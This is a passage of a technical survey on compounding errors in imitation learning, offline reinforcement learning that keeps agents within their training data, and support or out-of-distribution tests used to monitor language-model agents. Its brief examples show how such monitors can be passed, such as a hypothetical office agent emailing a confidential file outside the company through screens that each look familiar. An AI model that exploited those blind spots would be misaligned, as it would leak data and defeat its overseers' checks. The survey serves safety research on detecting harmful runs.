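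The proof measures error by run instead of by step, using the chance that the agent and the expert would choose differently at least once in a run. This chance is the same on the expert's runs as on the agent's own, because the two can only diverge after their first disagreement. A per-step error rate doesn't carry over from the expert's states to the agent's in this way. The agent loses at most R times the chance of any disagreement in a run.

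Each condition matters:

- **Reward scale.** If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound is linear in the run length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can generally do better in that case, even one that queries the expert.
- **Policy class.** The number of policies must not grow with the run. A single network used at every step can meet this condition. If each step has a separate rule, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic cost returns, which is how they explain the difference from Rajaraman and colleagues' result.
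- **Expert.** If the expert acts at random, the number of runs needed can again grow as H² when every step earns a reward.
- **Optimization error.** If training ends with a log loss that is ε_opt per run above the minimum, the extra loss is of the order of R·ε_opt. But the log loss of a run is a sum over its steps. A shortfall of 0.0001 nats per step comes to 0.01 over 100 steps and 0.1 over 1,000, so run length can come back in through imperfect training.

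The same caution applies if no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. If the mismatch is measured as a mistake rate per step, the guarantee for a policy that minimizes mistakes includes the factor RH. If it is measured as a sufficiently strong distance between distributions of whole runs, the guarantee for a policy that minimizes log loss includes only the factor R.

In experiments with runs of 50 to 500 steps, rewards were scaled so that the expert's total stayed the same at every length. The cloned policy's shortfall relative to the expert hardly changed with length for a simulated walker and shrank slightly for the Atari game BeamRider. The shortfall grew with length when a small language model had to close sequences of brackets. Longer bracket sequences needed a more complex policy, so the condition on the policy class no longer held.

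### Continuous actions and exponential growth

These guarantees require the learner to reproduce the expert's exact action most of the time. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the learner may come extremely close but never match. Every run then contains a disagreement, so counting disagreements is not useful.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small deviations can grow exponentially in this setting. Consider a quantity x that the expert keeps at 0:

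next x = ±1.05 · x + u

The learner chooses the action u without knowing whether the sign is plus or minus, and it can't infer the sign from the expert's data, which contain only x = 0 and u = 0. If the learner adopts a rule u = kx, each step multiplies any deviation by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on the sign. At least one of these factors has a size of 1.05 or more, and with the corresponding sign, a deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 within 142 steps. A policy with memory could infer the sign from how x changed and cancel the drift, so the result depends on the type of policy.

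Their main result is more surprising because it concerns stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. The system is stable when left alone and when the expert controls it, yet a policy that closely imitates the expert can still make it unstable. If learners are restricted to smooth, memoryless policies with the same noise in every state, the error in operation over H steps can be at least on the order of 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A weaker version covers smooth policies whose noise varies with the state.

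If the system may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^H and applies to every learner that uses only expert data, including learners with memory. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow with the logarithm of H. Both lower bounds hold however the learner uses the data, so they also cover offline reinforcement learning from expert runs.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the kind of stable system used in their proof. As training continued, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but its error when it controlled the system rose. Random actions did better than the learned policies over long runs because the system damped the effects of the random actions. This is strong evidence against judging an agent by its accuracy on the expert's states, although the system was designed to be difficult.

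### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

Two common practices in robotics can prevent this growth. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain when each works.

In action chunking, the policy observes the state, chooses a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing again. In a stable system, deviations shrink by themselves, and the danger comes from a learned policy that reacts to them wrongly. Chunking reduces this danger by giving the system time to settle between reactions. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the squared error over a run of any length is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data. The constant and the required chunk length depend on how stable the system is.

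Predicting a chunk of several actions but executing only the first doesn't give the same protection as executing the whole chunk. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate considerably. But on HalfCheetah, which is unstable without feedback, chunking badly hurt performance.

For unstable systems, the remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out in some demonstrations, but log the actions the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert can stabilize the system, training on an equal mix of clean and noisy runs gives a squared error that, relative to the error on that mix, grows at most linearly with run length. On HalfCheetah, this performed about as well as DAgger, even though all the data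 was collected in advance.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavioral cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert stabilizes the system and naturally visits a sufficiently smooth and broad distribution of states.

### Which assumptions change

The results use different measures of error and hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step and make the run longer. Foster and colleagues fix the number of expert runs. Under their conditions, the chance of any mistake in a run stays about the same as runs get longer, so the rate of first mistakes per step falls. Simchowitz and colleagues measure how close actions are to the expert's instead of whether they match exactly. In their setting, a small deviation can grow even though no single action looks like a clear mistake.

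| Result | Main assumptions | Growth with run length H |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed mistake rate on the expert's states; no recovery | Up to εH² |
| DAgger | Fixed mistake rate on the agent's own states; each mistake costs at most μ | At most μεH |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Fixed number of expert runs; finite states; unknown dynamics | H² in the worst case |
| Foster and colleagues | Fixed number of expert runs; deterministic expert in a policy class that doesn't grow | None if the total reward is bounded; H if each step can earn up to 1 |
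| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; small average deviation on the expert's states | Exponential in the worst case, up to a cap |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunking | Continuous actions; system stable without feedback | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, noisy data | Continuous actions; smooth system that the expert stabilizes | At most linear |

Zhang and colleagues treat stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability, since both limit how long a disturbance matters. They also point out that the usual measures of coverage, such as concentrability, don't detect exponential compounding of errors. The expert's data match the distribution of states the expert visits, so coverage looks perfect even though the data may contain nothing about states slightly off the expert's path.

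### From a step pass rate to a run

The first-mistake argument also applies to a support test if "mistake" means an action outside the thresholded support. The number of steps without evidence behind them then grows, though those steps may or may not turn out badly. If a 1,000-step run has a failure rate of 0.001 per step and never returns to the data, an average of 368 steps fall at or after the first unsupported action. This calculation leaves out departures caused by random transitions.

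A pass rate that sounds high may be too low for a long run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the longest run that an agent completes without error with probability s, if each step succeeds independently with probability p:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

If each step has a 99% pass rate, a 69-step run has an even chance of being clean. That length rises to 693 steps at 99.9% and about 6,930 at 99.99%. For 95% of 1,000-step runs to be clean, no more than about one step in 19,500 can fail.

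Real failures are rarely independent, which makes the per-step pass rate less informative about whole runs. A pass rate of 99.9% over 1,000-step runs could come from an agent that fails at every step of one run in a thousand, or from one that fails exactly once in every run. The share of runs with any failure is 0.1% in the first case and 100% in the second, so a support test should report that share as well as the per-step rate.

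The states used in the test also matter. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of steps in familiar states but on 1% of steps after its first failure. A 1,000-step run then contains 4.3 failures on average, compared with one at a constant 0.1% rate. A test that uses only recorded states would still measure 0.1%, because it never includes the states that the agent's own failures lead to. Foster and colleagues' result allows whole-run agreement to carry over from the expert's runs to the agent's own, but it relies on an expert with one action per state, and a dataset's support often includes several.

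A failure matters more when the agent can't recover from it. If an agent leaves the support of the data for three steps and then returns, the gap in its evidence is small, but if it stays outside, the gap lasts for the rest of the run. A useful record would therefore include when the run first left the support and how long it took to return. An agent that stops and asks for help when it leaves the support can recover from some exits that it otherwise couldn't.

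With continuous actions, the test also has to check the state at each step. In the example with x, a deviation of 0.001 leads to actions almost identical to the expert's. A test that only checks whether each action is within a tolerance of the expert's could pass a hundred of them while x drifts away from anything in the data.

### Error growth in long language-model runs

A language-model agent usually reads its own earlier outputs before producing the next one, so a mistake immediately becomes part of its state, even if nothing has changed in the outside world.

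Sinha and colleagues tested the effect with a task that needs no planning. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number in a list it has been given, and adds that number to a running total. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake didn't automatically count against later turns. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn when answering without reasoning. But accuracy per turn fell over the task, and even for the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

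To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, so earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. Some models also became less accurate by turn 100 with an error-free history, so length mattered too. The effect of length almost disappeared in very large models, but they still made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

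When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their answers no longer depended on earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the history omitted the reasoning from earlier turns. Limiting the history to the most recent turns also helped other models, but this works only if the agent doesn't need the older information. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results.

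Evidence from more realistic tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating or building on its own errors. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These percentages cover only failed runs, rely on subjective labels, and don't show how much each mistake raised the error rate.

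Long chains of dependent steps don't always fail. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports on a model that computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls, and presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. If each call had to be right the first time, even a 50% chance of completing the whole chain correctly would require 99.65% accuracy per call. Repeating basic operations and comparing the answers made the method more reliable by keeping some errors from reaching the next step.

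Parts of the same task can also fail at different rates. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task without reasoning. At each step, the model had to process a record, recognize codes it had seen before and increase a counter by one. The rate of first errors in recognizing codes rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the task to 0.011 in the second. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for processing records changed little.

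This rise probably had more to do with the task than with earlier mistakes. Codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognize in the second half. The additional errors came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. To show that mistakes cause more mistakes, an experiment therefore has to change the history rather than only measure whether errors increase over a run.

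In Serval's test on the counter, he replaced the model's count around step 100 with a number that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept adding one correctly, so a check that compared each line only with the line before it would have passed these steps. When a message with the true count preceded every later step, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20 runs, but this relied on a program that already had the right answer.

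## Is behavior that stays within the data safe?

People who record a robot's runs usually try to avoid accidents, and they tend to stop a run that is going wrong. Their log therefore contains mostly safe behavior, so an agent that stays within it may be safe even if nobody has labeled any harm. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for this view. It reports that offline agents often behaved well after training on plainly wrong rewards, and proves a theorem that explains why.

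If every state in the data is safe, then by definition a run that never leaves the data never reaches an unsafe state. By the theorem, sufficiently pessimistic training produces agents that rarely leave the data. Most of the objections concern the assumption that the data contain only safe states.

### The survival-instinct theorem

Let μ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and let c_μ(s, a) be 1 for a pair outside its support and 0 for a pair inside. Let r̃ be the reward labels, which may be wrong, and let V^π(f) be the expected discounted total of any quantity f over the runs of policy π. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

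maximize V^π(r̃) subject to V^π(c_μ) ≤ 0

The agent collects as much labeled reward as it can without ever leaving the data. This constraint follows from pessimism rather than being programmed in, because the algorithm has to do well under every reward function that matches the labels inside the data, including functions that heavily penalize leaving it.

The penalty for leaving the data has to be large enough to make staying the better option. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every recorded step has a reward of −1, so staying in the data forever is worth −100. If the algorithm also assigns −1 per step outside the data, as MOReL would with κ = 1, leaving is worth −100 too and the agent gains nothing by staying. At −2 per step, leaving is worth −200, so staying is better.

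The theorem's safety guarantee needs these conditions, where δ is a small tolerance:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The labels are bounded | −1 ≤ r̃(s, a) ≤ 1 |
| Some policy never leaves the data | V^π(c_μ) ≤ 0 for some π |
| The best such policy, π†, has a bounded visitation ratio | d_π†(s, a)/μ(s, a) ≤ C for some finite C |
| A small allowance for leaving brings only a small gain in labeled reward, κ(δ) | κ(δ) ≤ K, and κ(δ) → 0 as δ → 0 |
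| The algorithm is pessimistic enough | It does nearly as well as π† under every reward that equals r̃ in the data and lies between −(K/δ + 2) and 1 elsewhere |

With high probability, the learned policy then satisfies

(1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the run has left the supported states by step t) ≤ δ + κ(δ) + o(1)

where o(1) is an error that vanishes as the dataset grows without limit. None of these conditions requires the labels to be correct. A corollary follows: if the data cover only safe states, and a safe policy exists that stays within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability.

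The left side of the bound equals the average of γ^T, where T is the first step outside the data. Late departures therefore add little to it, as in MOReL's bound. Li and colleagues also give a version of the bound for runs of fixed length.

### Positive data bias

An agent can survive without doing its job. Li and colleagues define positive data bias to explain why agents trained with wrong rewards often performed well too. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a class of rewards if every policy that solves the constrained problem to within δ, for any reward in the class, comes within ε + O(δ) of the best true return. When ε is small, almost any policy that stays within the data does the task well.

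Data from a single optimal policy have this property, since following that policy is the only way to stay in the data. Data from weak policies can have it too if bad runs end early. Li and colleagues illustrate this "length bias" with a grid where an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. The recorded runs were poor, but those that touched lava ended immediately, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic agent treats an early end as the worst outcome, so it learned to reach the key with all three kinds of wrong reward. Behavioral cloning failed because it copied steps that led to the lava.

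If an expert occasionally takes a very bad action, that action is in the support, and a wrong reward may favor it. This can destroy the bias, even though imitating the expert would still work well.

### Agents trained on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those trained with correct rewards and those used for tuning. The main experiments covered 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. The wrong reward labels were zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

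The table shows average scores for ATAC, one of the study's two provably pessimistic algorithms. ATAC trains its policy against unfavorable value estimates that still fit the data. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from many stages of training, and "medium-expert" data from a mix of medium and expert runs.

| Dataset | Recorded behavior | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
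|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The first three datasets have a strong length bias because a run ends when the robot falls. In the medium Hopper data, the robot stayed up for 457 steps on average. After training on the negated reward, it stayed up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps.

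HalfCheetah runs never end early, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. In most cases, agents trained with wrong rewards performed about as well as the recorded behavior or worse. On the medium-expert data, where recorded scores range from about 0 to nearly 100, ATAC did much worse than the average recorded run.

On the medium-replay Hopper data with the negated reward, PSPI, the other algorithm with proven pessimism, produced an agent that was safe in the sense of not falling but useless at the task. It kept the robot up for all 1,000 steps but scored 31, about what Hopper gets for standing still. With the true reward, PSPI scored 101.

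On the robot-arm tasks, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards mostly matched or beat behavioral cloning. On a peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC with the negated reward succeeded 92% of the time. But Li and colleagues had modified the environment so that each run ended at success, which marks the goal as a place where the agent can stay. They note that the original environment's data generally lack a positive bias, since every run there lasts 500 steps.

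Two details weaken the evidence. For each dataset, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the algorithms' pessimism and kept the one with the best true score, which someone without the true reward couldn't do. The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones, so a method with a conservative value penalty may still lack the survival instinct.

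### The safety test

Li and colleagues tested the corollary on 16 Safety Gymnasium datasets, which cover two robots and four types of task at two difficulty levels. They deleted every transition that incurred a cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the remaining data with the correct rewards. They counted an agent as safe if its normalized cost was at most 1, or a total cost of about 34 per run.

ATAC exceeded the limit on 7 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 10. The best of several specialized safe-learning algorithms, chosen separately for each task, exceeded it on 9. Simple filtering was therefore competitive, although Li and colleagues chose the settings by measuring the trained agents' costs.

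ATAC did worst on the four tasks where the robot has to circle an area, with costs from 2.8 to 6.0 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that learning a safe policy from these datasets is hard, since other algorithms struggled too. But one specialized algorithm met the limit on the easier circle task for the simpler robot, with a cost of 0.69 times the limit.

Even the successes differ from what the corollary describes. The agents had trained on no costly transitions, yet the lowest cost in the test was 0.51 of the limit, or about 17 per run. Filtering makes the first premise true, at least for the recorded transitions, but it can make the second false. If every recorded route to the warehouse shelf includes a costly transition, deleting those transitions leaves no complete route. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy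 that stays in the data.

### When the premises fail

The most direct problem is that the data may contain harmful behavior. Before training Hopper and Walker2d agents on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot fell. Otherwise, an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the support. With the falls deleted, the data has no continuation after the steps that led to them, so a pessimistic agent learns to avoid those steps. But someone has to identify the falls first. In a log of office work or medical treatment, that means deciding which of thousands of recorded steps did harm, and the support criterion was appealing because it would not require this.

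A log can also be bad throughout. Li and colleagues warn that if the data's bias conflicts with the user's intention, even the right reward won't produce the right behavior. For example, an agent trained on socially biased decisions tends to preserve the bias, and relabeling the decisions with a different reward doesn't easily remove it.

The theorem also assumes that the environment hasn't changed since the data was recorded. Suppose the warehouse repaints its ramp with slippery paint. The log's states include the ramp and the robot's position but not the paint, so every new slow descent is still well inside the support. A support test would pass all of them, even though the recorded descents are no longer evidence of what happens on the ramp.

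Rare harms may be missing from the logged data. If a slow descent injures someone once in 10,000 times, a log of 3,000 descents has a 74% chance of containing no injury. The log then appears to cover only safe states, even though a fleet that makes 100,000 descents would cause about ten injuries on average. In the theorem, this gap between the log and the true distribution is part of the error that vanishes with infinite data. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions does not help, because the descent is a familiar action.

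The corollary also treats safety as a property of single states. The office agent that read a confidential file and then emailed someone outside the company visited only familiar screens, each harmless by itself. If the state records only the screen, both premises hold and the harmful run still passes.

### Why broader data can weaken the protection

More varied data usually help an agent with the right reward, since the best policy within the data can only improve. But every new kind of run also adds to the behaviors that count as within the data, and the agent uses the reward to choose among them. If the reward is faulty, a narrow log leaves the agent few behaviors to choose from.

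Suppose the warehouse log contains only slow descents and the reward function mistakenly gives higher scores for speed. The mistake has no effect on the ramp, because the support constraint rules out fast descents, which are not in the log. Then the operators add 200 fast descents from a test with an empty robot, all completed without an accident. The constraint now allows fast descents and the reward function favors them, so a loaded robot takes the ramp too fast and tips over.

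The Hopper results fit this explanation. With the negated reward, ATAC scored 91.5 on the medium data and 48.1 on the more varied medium-replay data, although with the true reward the varied data gave the higher score. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt when good rewards aren't available, contrary to the usual advice to collect data as broadly as possible. Likewise, adding unusual runs to the reference data for a trajectory support test reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful runs through.

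### Adding a limit on cost

Safe offline reinforcement learning doesn't rely on the data being harmless. Each recorded step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy has to keep its expected total cost within a budget. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, write the problem as

maximize V^π(r) subject to KL(π‖π_β) ≤ ε and V^π(c) ≤ l

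where c is the cost and l the budget. The KL condition keeps the policy close to the behavior policy. The budget excludes recorded behavior that did too much harm.

During training, the policy change that would increase the reward may conflict with the one that would reduce the cost. When that happens, Guo and colleagues remove from each change the part that works against the other, then average the two.

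They also prove that, without the budget, a learned policy that stays near the behavior policy has an expected cost of at most the behavior policy's own cost plus a term that grows with the divergence between the two. An agent that stays close to a reckless driver's behavior can therefore be about as reckless.

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) examines two kinds of dataset that a policy should not aim to stay close to. In "tempting" datasets, the policies that collected the data exceeded the cost limit and so earned more reward than the best safe policy could. Staying within such data gives unsafe behavior. In "conservative" datasets, the recorded policies had low costs but also low rewards, so staying close means doing the task badly. Both kinds are common because the best safe policy is rarely available to collect data.

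When the data cover all kinds of behavior, giving more weight to the safe, high-reward parts can solve the problem. Yao and colleagues found that this didn't work well on tempting data, which lacked the necessary examples. Their method instead trains a diffusion model to generate new partial runs with a chosen low cost and high reward. Other models fill in the actions and estimate the rewards and costs, and a version of BCQ with a cost limit then learns from the result. This is a difficulty for a support criterion because the generated runs are predictions, so a policy can stay inside the generated data and still be in a situation nobody has observed.

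### The sepsis study

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of limit in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 18,923 intensive-care stays, divided into four-hour steps. At each step, the agent chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Its reward was higher when a standard organ-failure score was lower.

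A "guardian" estimated the density of each combination of patient state and treatment, and flagged combinations whose density was below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded combinations fell below it. Training limited how often the policy reached flagged combinations. Two other constraints were based on medical knowledge. Blood oxygen saturation should be at least 92%, and urine output should be at least 0.5 milliliters per kilogram of body weight per hour.

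Yan and colleagues tested the two kinds of limit separately and together, in a simulator that predicted each patient's next state from similar recorded cases.

| Limits during training | Average total reward | Estimated mortality | Doses matching the doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | Not reported | Almost none |
| Cost limits only | 7.7 | Not reported | Almost none |
| Guardian only | 112.3 | 2.3% | 57% |
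| Both | 111.0 | 1.4% | 55% |
| Doctors' recorded treatment | 73.5 | 6.3% | – |

The policy with only cost limits reduced the share of simulated states with low oxygen or low urine output. But it reached states far from those of any recorded patient, where the simulator had no similar cases to draw on, so the reduction is weak evidence of safety. A cost limit depends on predicting costs correctly, and the guardian keeps the policy where those predictions have some basis. Yan and colleagues likewise assign model reliability to the guardian and patient safety to the cost limits.

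The guardian alone also reduced the number of unsafe states, which fits Li and colleagues' argument, since doctors generally try to keep patients out of such states. Adding the cost limits lowered estimated mortality further, to 78% below the figure for the doctors' treatment.

That 78% is a prediction from a simulator built on the same patient records, and no patient received the treatments. Doctors may also have chosen doses for reasons that the study's 13 patient variables don't capture. If so, patients who look alike in the records may have differed in ways that affected their survival, and that difference would appear in the simulator as an effect of the treatment. The cost limits apply to expected totals, so a policy can meet them on average while a few patients spend a long time below the thresholds.

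### Unfamiliar behavior that does no harm

A support criterion can also reject behavior that is harmless or valuable. A treatment that no doctor in the records tried would count as out-of-distribution even if it worked better than all the others. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming, for their performance guarantee, that the data cover everything the best policy does.

A support constraint could easily reject a harmless trajectory. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes an MD5 computation that took 196 tool calls. Programmers normally get an MD5 fingerprint from a single library function, so a log of ordinary agent work would probably contain nothing like this run. The run did no harm, and it produced useful evidence about how long a chain of steps a model can complete. A test of support for the whole sequence would almost certainly reject it, though a test of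 each call separately might accept every one.

Whether to reject an unfamiliar run depends on how likely it is to be harmful and how much is at stake. The warehouse robot gets +10 for a delivery and −50 for tipping over. If stopping is worth 0, trying an unfamiliar route is worth 10 − 60p, where p is the chance of tipping over, so the robot should try it if p is below one in six. The support criterion can show that the route is unfamiliar, but it doesn't estimate p.

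Some methods in effect assume that p is high. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) treats states outside the demonstrations as probably unsafe. Its agent, SafeQIL, is given the reward for its task but not the safety rules. It learns from 40 safe runs by a human and, unlike an offline agent, also from practice in the environment.

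SafeQIL uses a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty of log φ(s), which is near zero when φ(s) is close to 1 and strongly negative when φ(s) is close to 0. Training also pushes the values of actions in those states below the value of a matched demonstrated step.

An earlier method scored each run by multiplying the probabilities for all its steps, so one very unfamiliar step could give the run a low score whatever followed. Papadopoulos and Vouros therefore chose to judge states rather than whole runs, which lets SafeQIL's agent recover value by returning to familiar states.

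The table compares SafeQIL with an agent that ignored safety, on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The human demonstrators incurred no safety costs on any of these tasks.

| Task | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, no constraint | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, no constraint | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 34.2 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 27.5 | 11.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 29.3 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 58.8 | 24.3 |
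| CarButton1 | 70.1 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| CarPush2 | 57.2 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced safety costs by 30% to 93%, so unfamiliarity was a useful warning sign in these tasks. But it earned less reward than the human on three of the four tasks, and its reward was negative on the two car tasks. The results for CarButton1 varied widely among the three training runs. Seo and colleagues' UNISafe filter similarly prevented failures but left more runs unfinished.

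Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute part of the problem to the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, and part to a classifier that may misclassify states far from those demonstrations. Because only 40 runs defined which states counted as familiar, SafeQIL probably penalized many harmless ones. It still incurred safety costs on every task, while the human incurred none.

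## Can support be measured for language-model agents?

A warehouse robot's log can show how often the robot took a ramp slowly. A language-model agent's actions are messages and tool calls (commands to other programs), and its state is the whole transcript so far. Simple counts don't work for such an agent, because any text is possible and almost no transcript occurs twice. A learned density model can replace the counts, but such models sometimes assign very high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs.

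### Every text has positive probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score zᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model computes token probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero, so every sequence of tokens has positive probability. The model's strict support is therefore all possible text, including every harmful command. Some systems drop the least likely tokens at each step, which gives those tokens zero probability, but a harmful command can consist entirely of common tokens.

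A different problem with a threshold is that one action can be worded in many ways. Suppose an office agent always answers a certain request by emailing a colleague, and it has 10,000 equally likely ways to write the email. Each version has a probability of 0.0001, so a threshold of 0.01 rejects all of them, even though the agent was certain to send one. The same threshold accepts a one-word command to delete a folder if that command has a probability of 0.02. A sensible test would add up the probabilities of all the emails that amount to the same action, but someone would have to decide which emails those are.

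Language models are easier to work with than robots in one respect: offline methods usually have to estimate the behavior policy, but anyone who still has the model that produced a log can compute its exact probability for any text. That probability isn't evidence about a command's consequences, though, because the model also assigns probabilities to commands that no logged run ever issued.

### Transcripts that almost never repeat

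*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that imitates a demonstrator in an environment that never restarts. In this setting, "the state is the whole history". As the office example showed, this definition distinguishes runs that reach the same menu by different routes, but it makes almost every state new.

After a few steps, a new run's history is unlikely to match any in the log. If each step has ten equally likely outcomes, there are a million possible histories after six steps. A log of 1,000 runs covers at most 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of new runs will be in an unrecorded state by then, even though nothing unusual has happened. Real transcripts vary far more, since a single changed date or file name makes a new history.

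### When density models prefer unfamiliar inputs

A density model trained on the log can assign a value to a transcript that the log doesn't contain, but experiments with images showed that such models can give high values to unfamiliar inputs. In the classic paper, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), models trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) gave higher likelihoods to SVHN (photographs of house numbers) than to CIFAR-10 itself. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) notes that the failure affected three kinds of model, and found that the likelihoods also depend on the prior distribution the designer chooses.

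This is partly because simple inputs get high likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. Correcting the likelihood for complexity made the same models effective at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation, which a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads and ten tails. Yet all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 tries, because so many sequences have roughly ten tails. Ordinary data similarly lie in a "typical set" and not at the peak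 of the density. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's likelihood is close to the likelihoods of known data, so an input can be flagged because its likelihood is too high. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

These experiments used images, but the coin example also applies to agents. A run in which an agent repeats one common action may have a higher likelihood than any useful run, so a test that rejects only low likelihoods would accept it.

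Density models have since worked on robot trajectories, with some limits. In *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025), a robot hand's controller samples several trajectories from a diffusion model of its task and uses their average likelihood to decide when it needs to recover. *DUO* (2026) uses diffusion models trained on D4RL data of one quality to detect runs of another quality. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar run gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was between 0.997 and 1.000 for random behavior, but near 0.5 for medium-quality runs when the reference was medium-replay data.

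That last result isn't clearly a failure for a support test. Many medium-replay runs resemble the medium ones, so those runs may well be inside the support. The detector could separate the two datasets only by how often each kind of run occurs.

### What counts as the same situation

Because exact matches are so rare, a support test for text has to use similarity. Usually, a network converts each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar transcripts have similar embeddings. The network therefore determines which situations count as the same. For example, two transcripts may differ only in whether an email goes to a colleague or a competitor. If the embedding mostly reflects the topic, the two will look alike, and a log full of internal emails will seem to support emailing the competitor. An embedding that is sensitive to every name would instead make each new customer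 look unfamiliar.

The choice of representation can greatly affect how well distance from successful runs detects failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured this distance for a customer-service agent using either text embeddings or the agent's internal activations. When GPT-4o played the customer, the two methods detected failed runs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.805 for text and 0.781 for activations. When another model played the customer, the text AUROC fell to 0.547, while the activation AUROC rose slightly to 0.810. The agent was the same in both cases, and the text embeddings had partly been measuring how the simulated customer wrote.

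### Closeness to a model of a trusted policy

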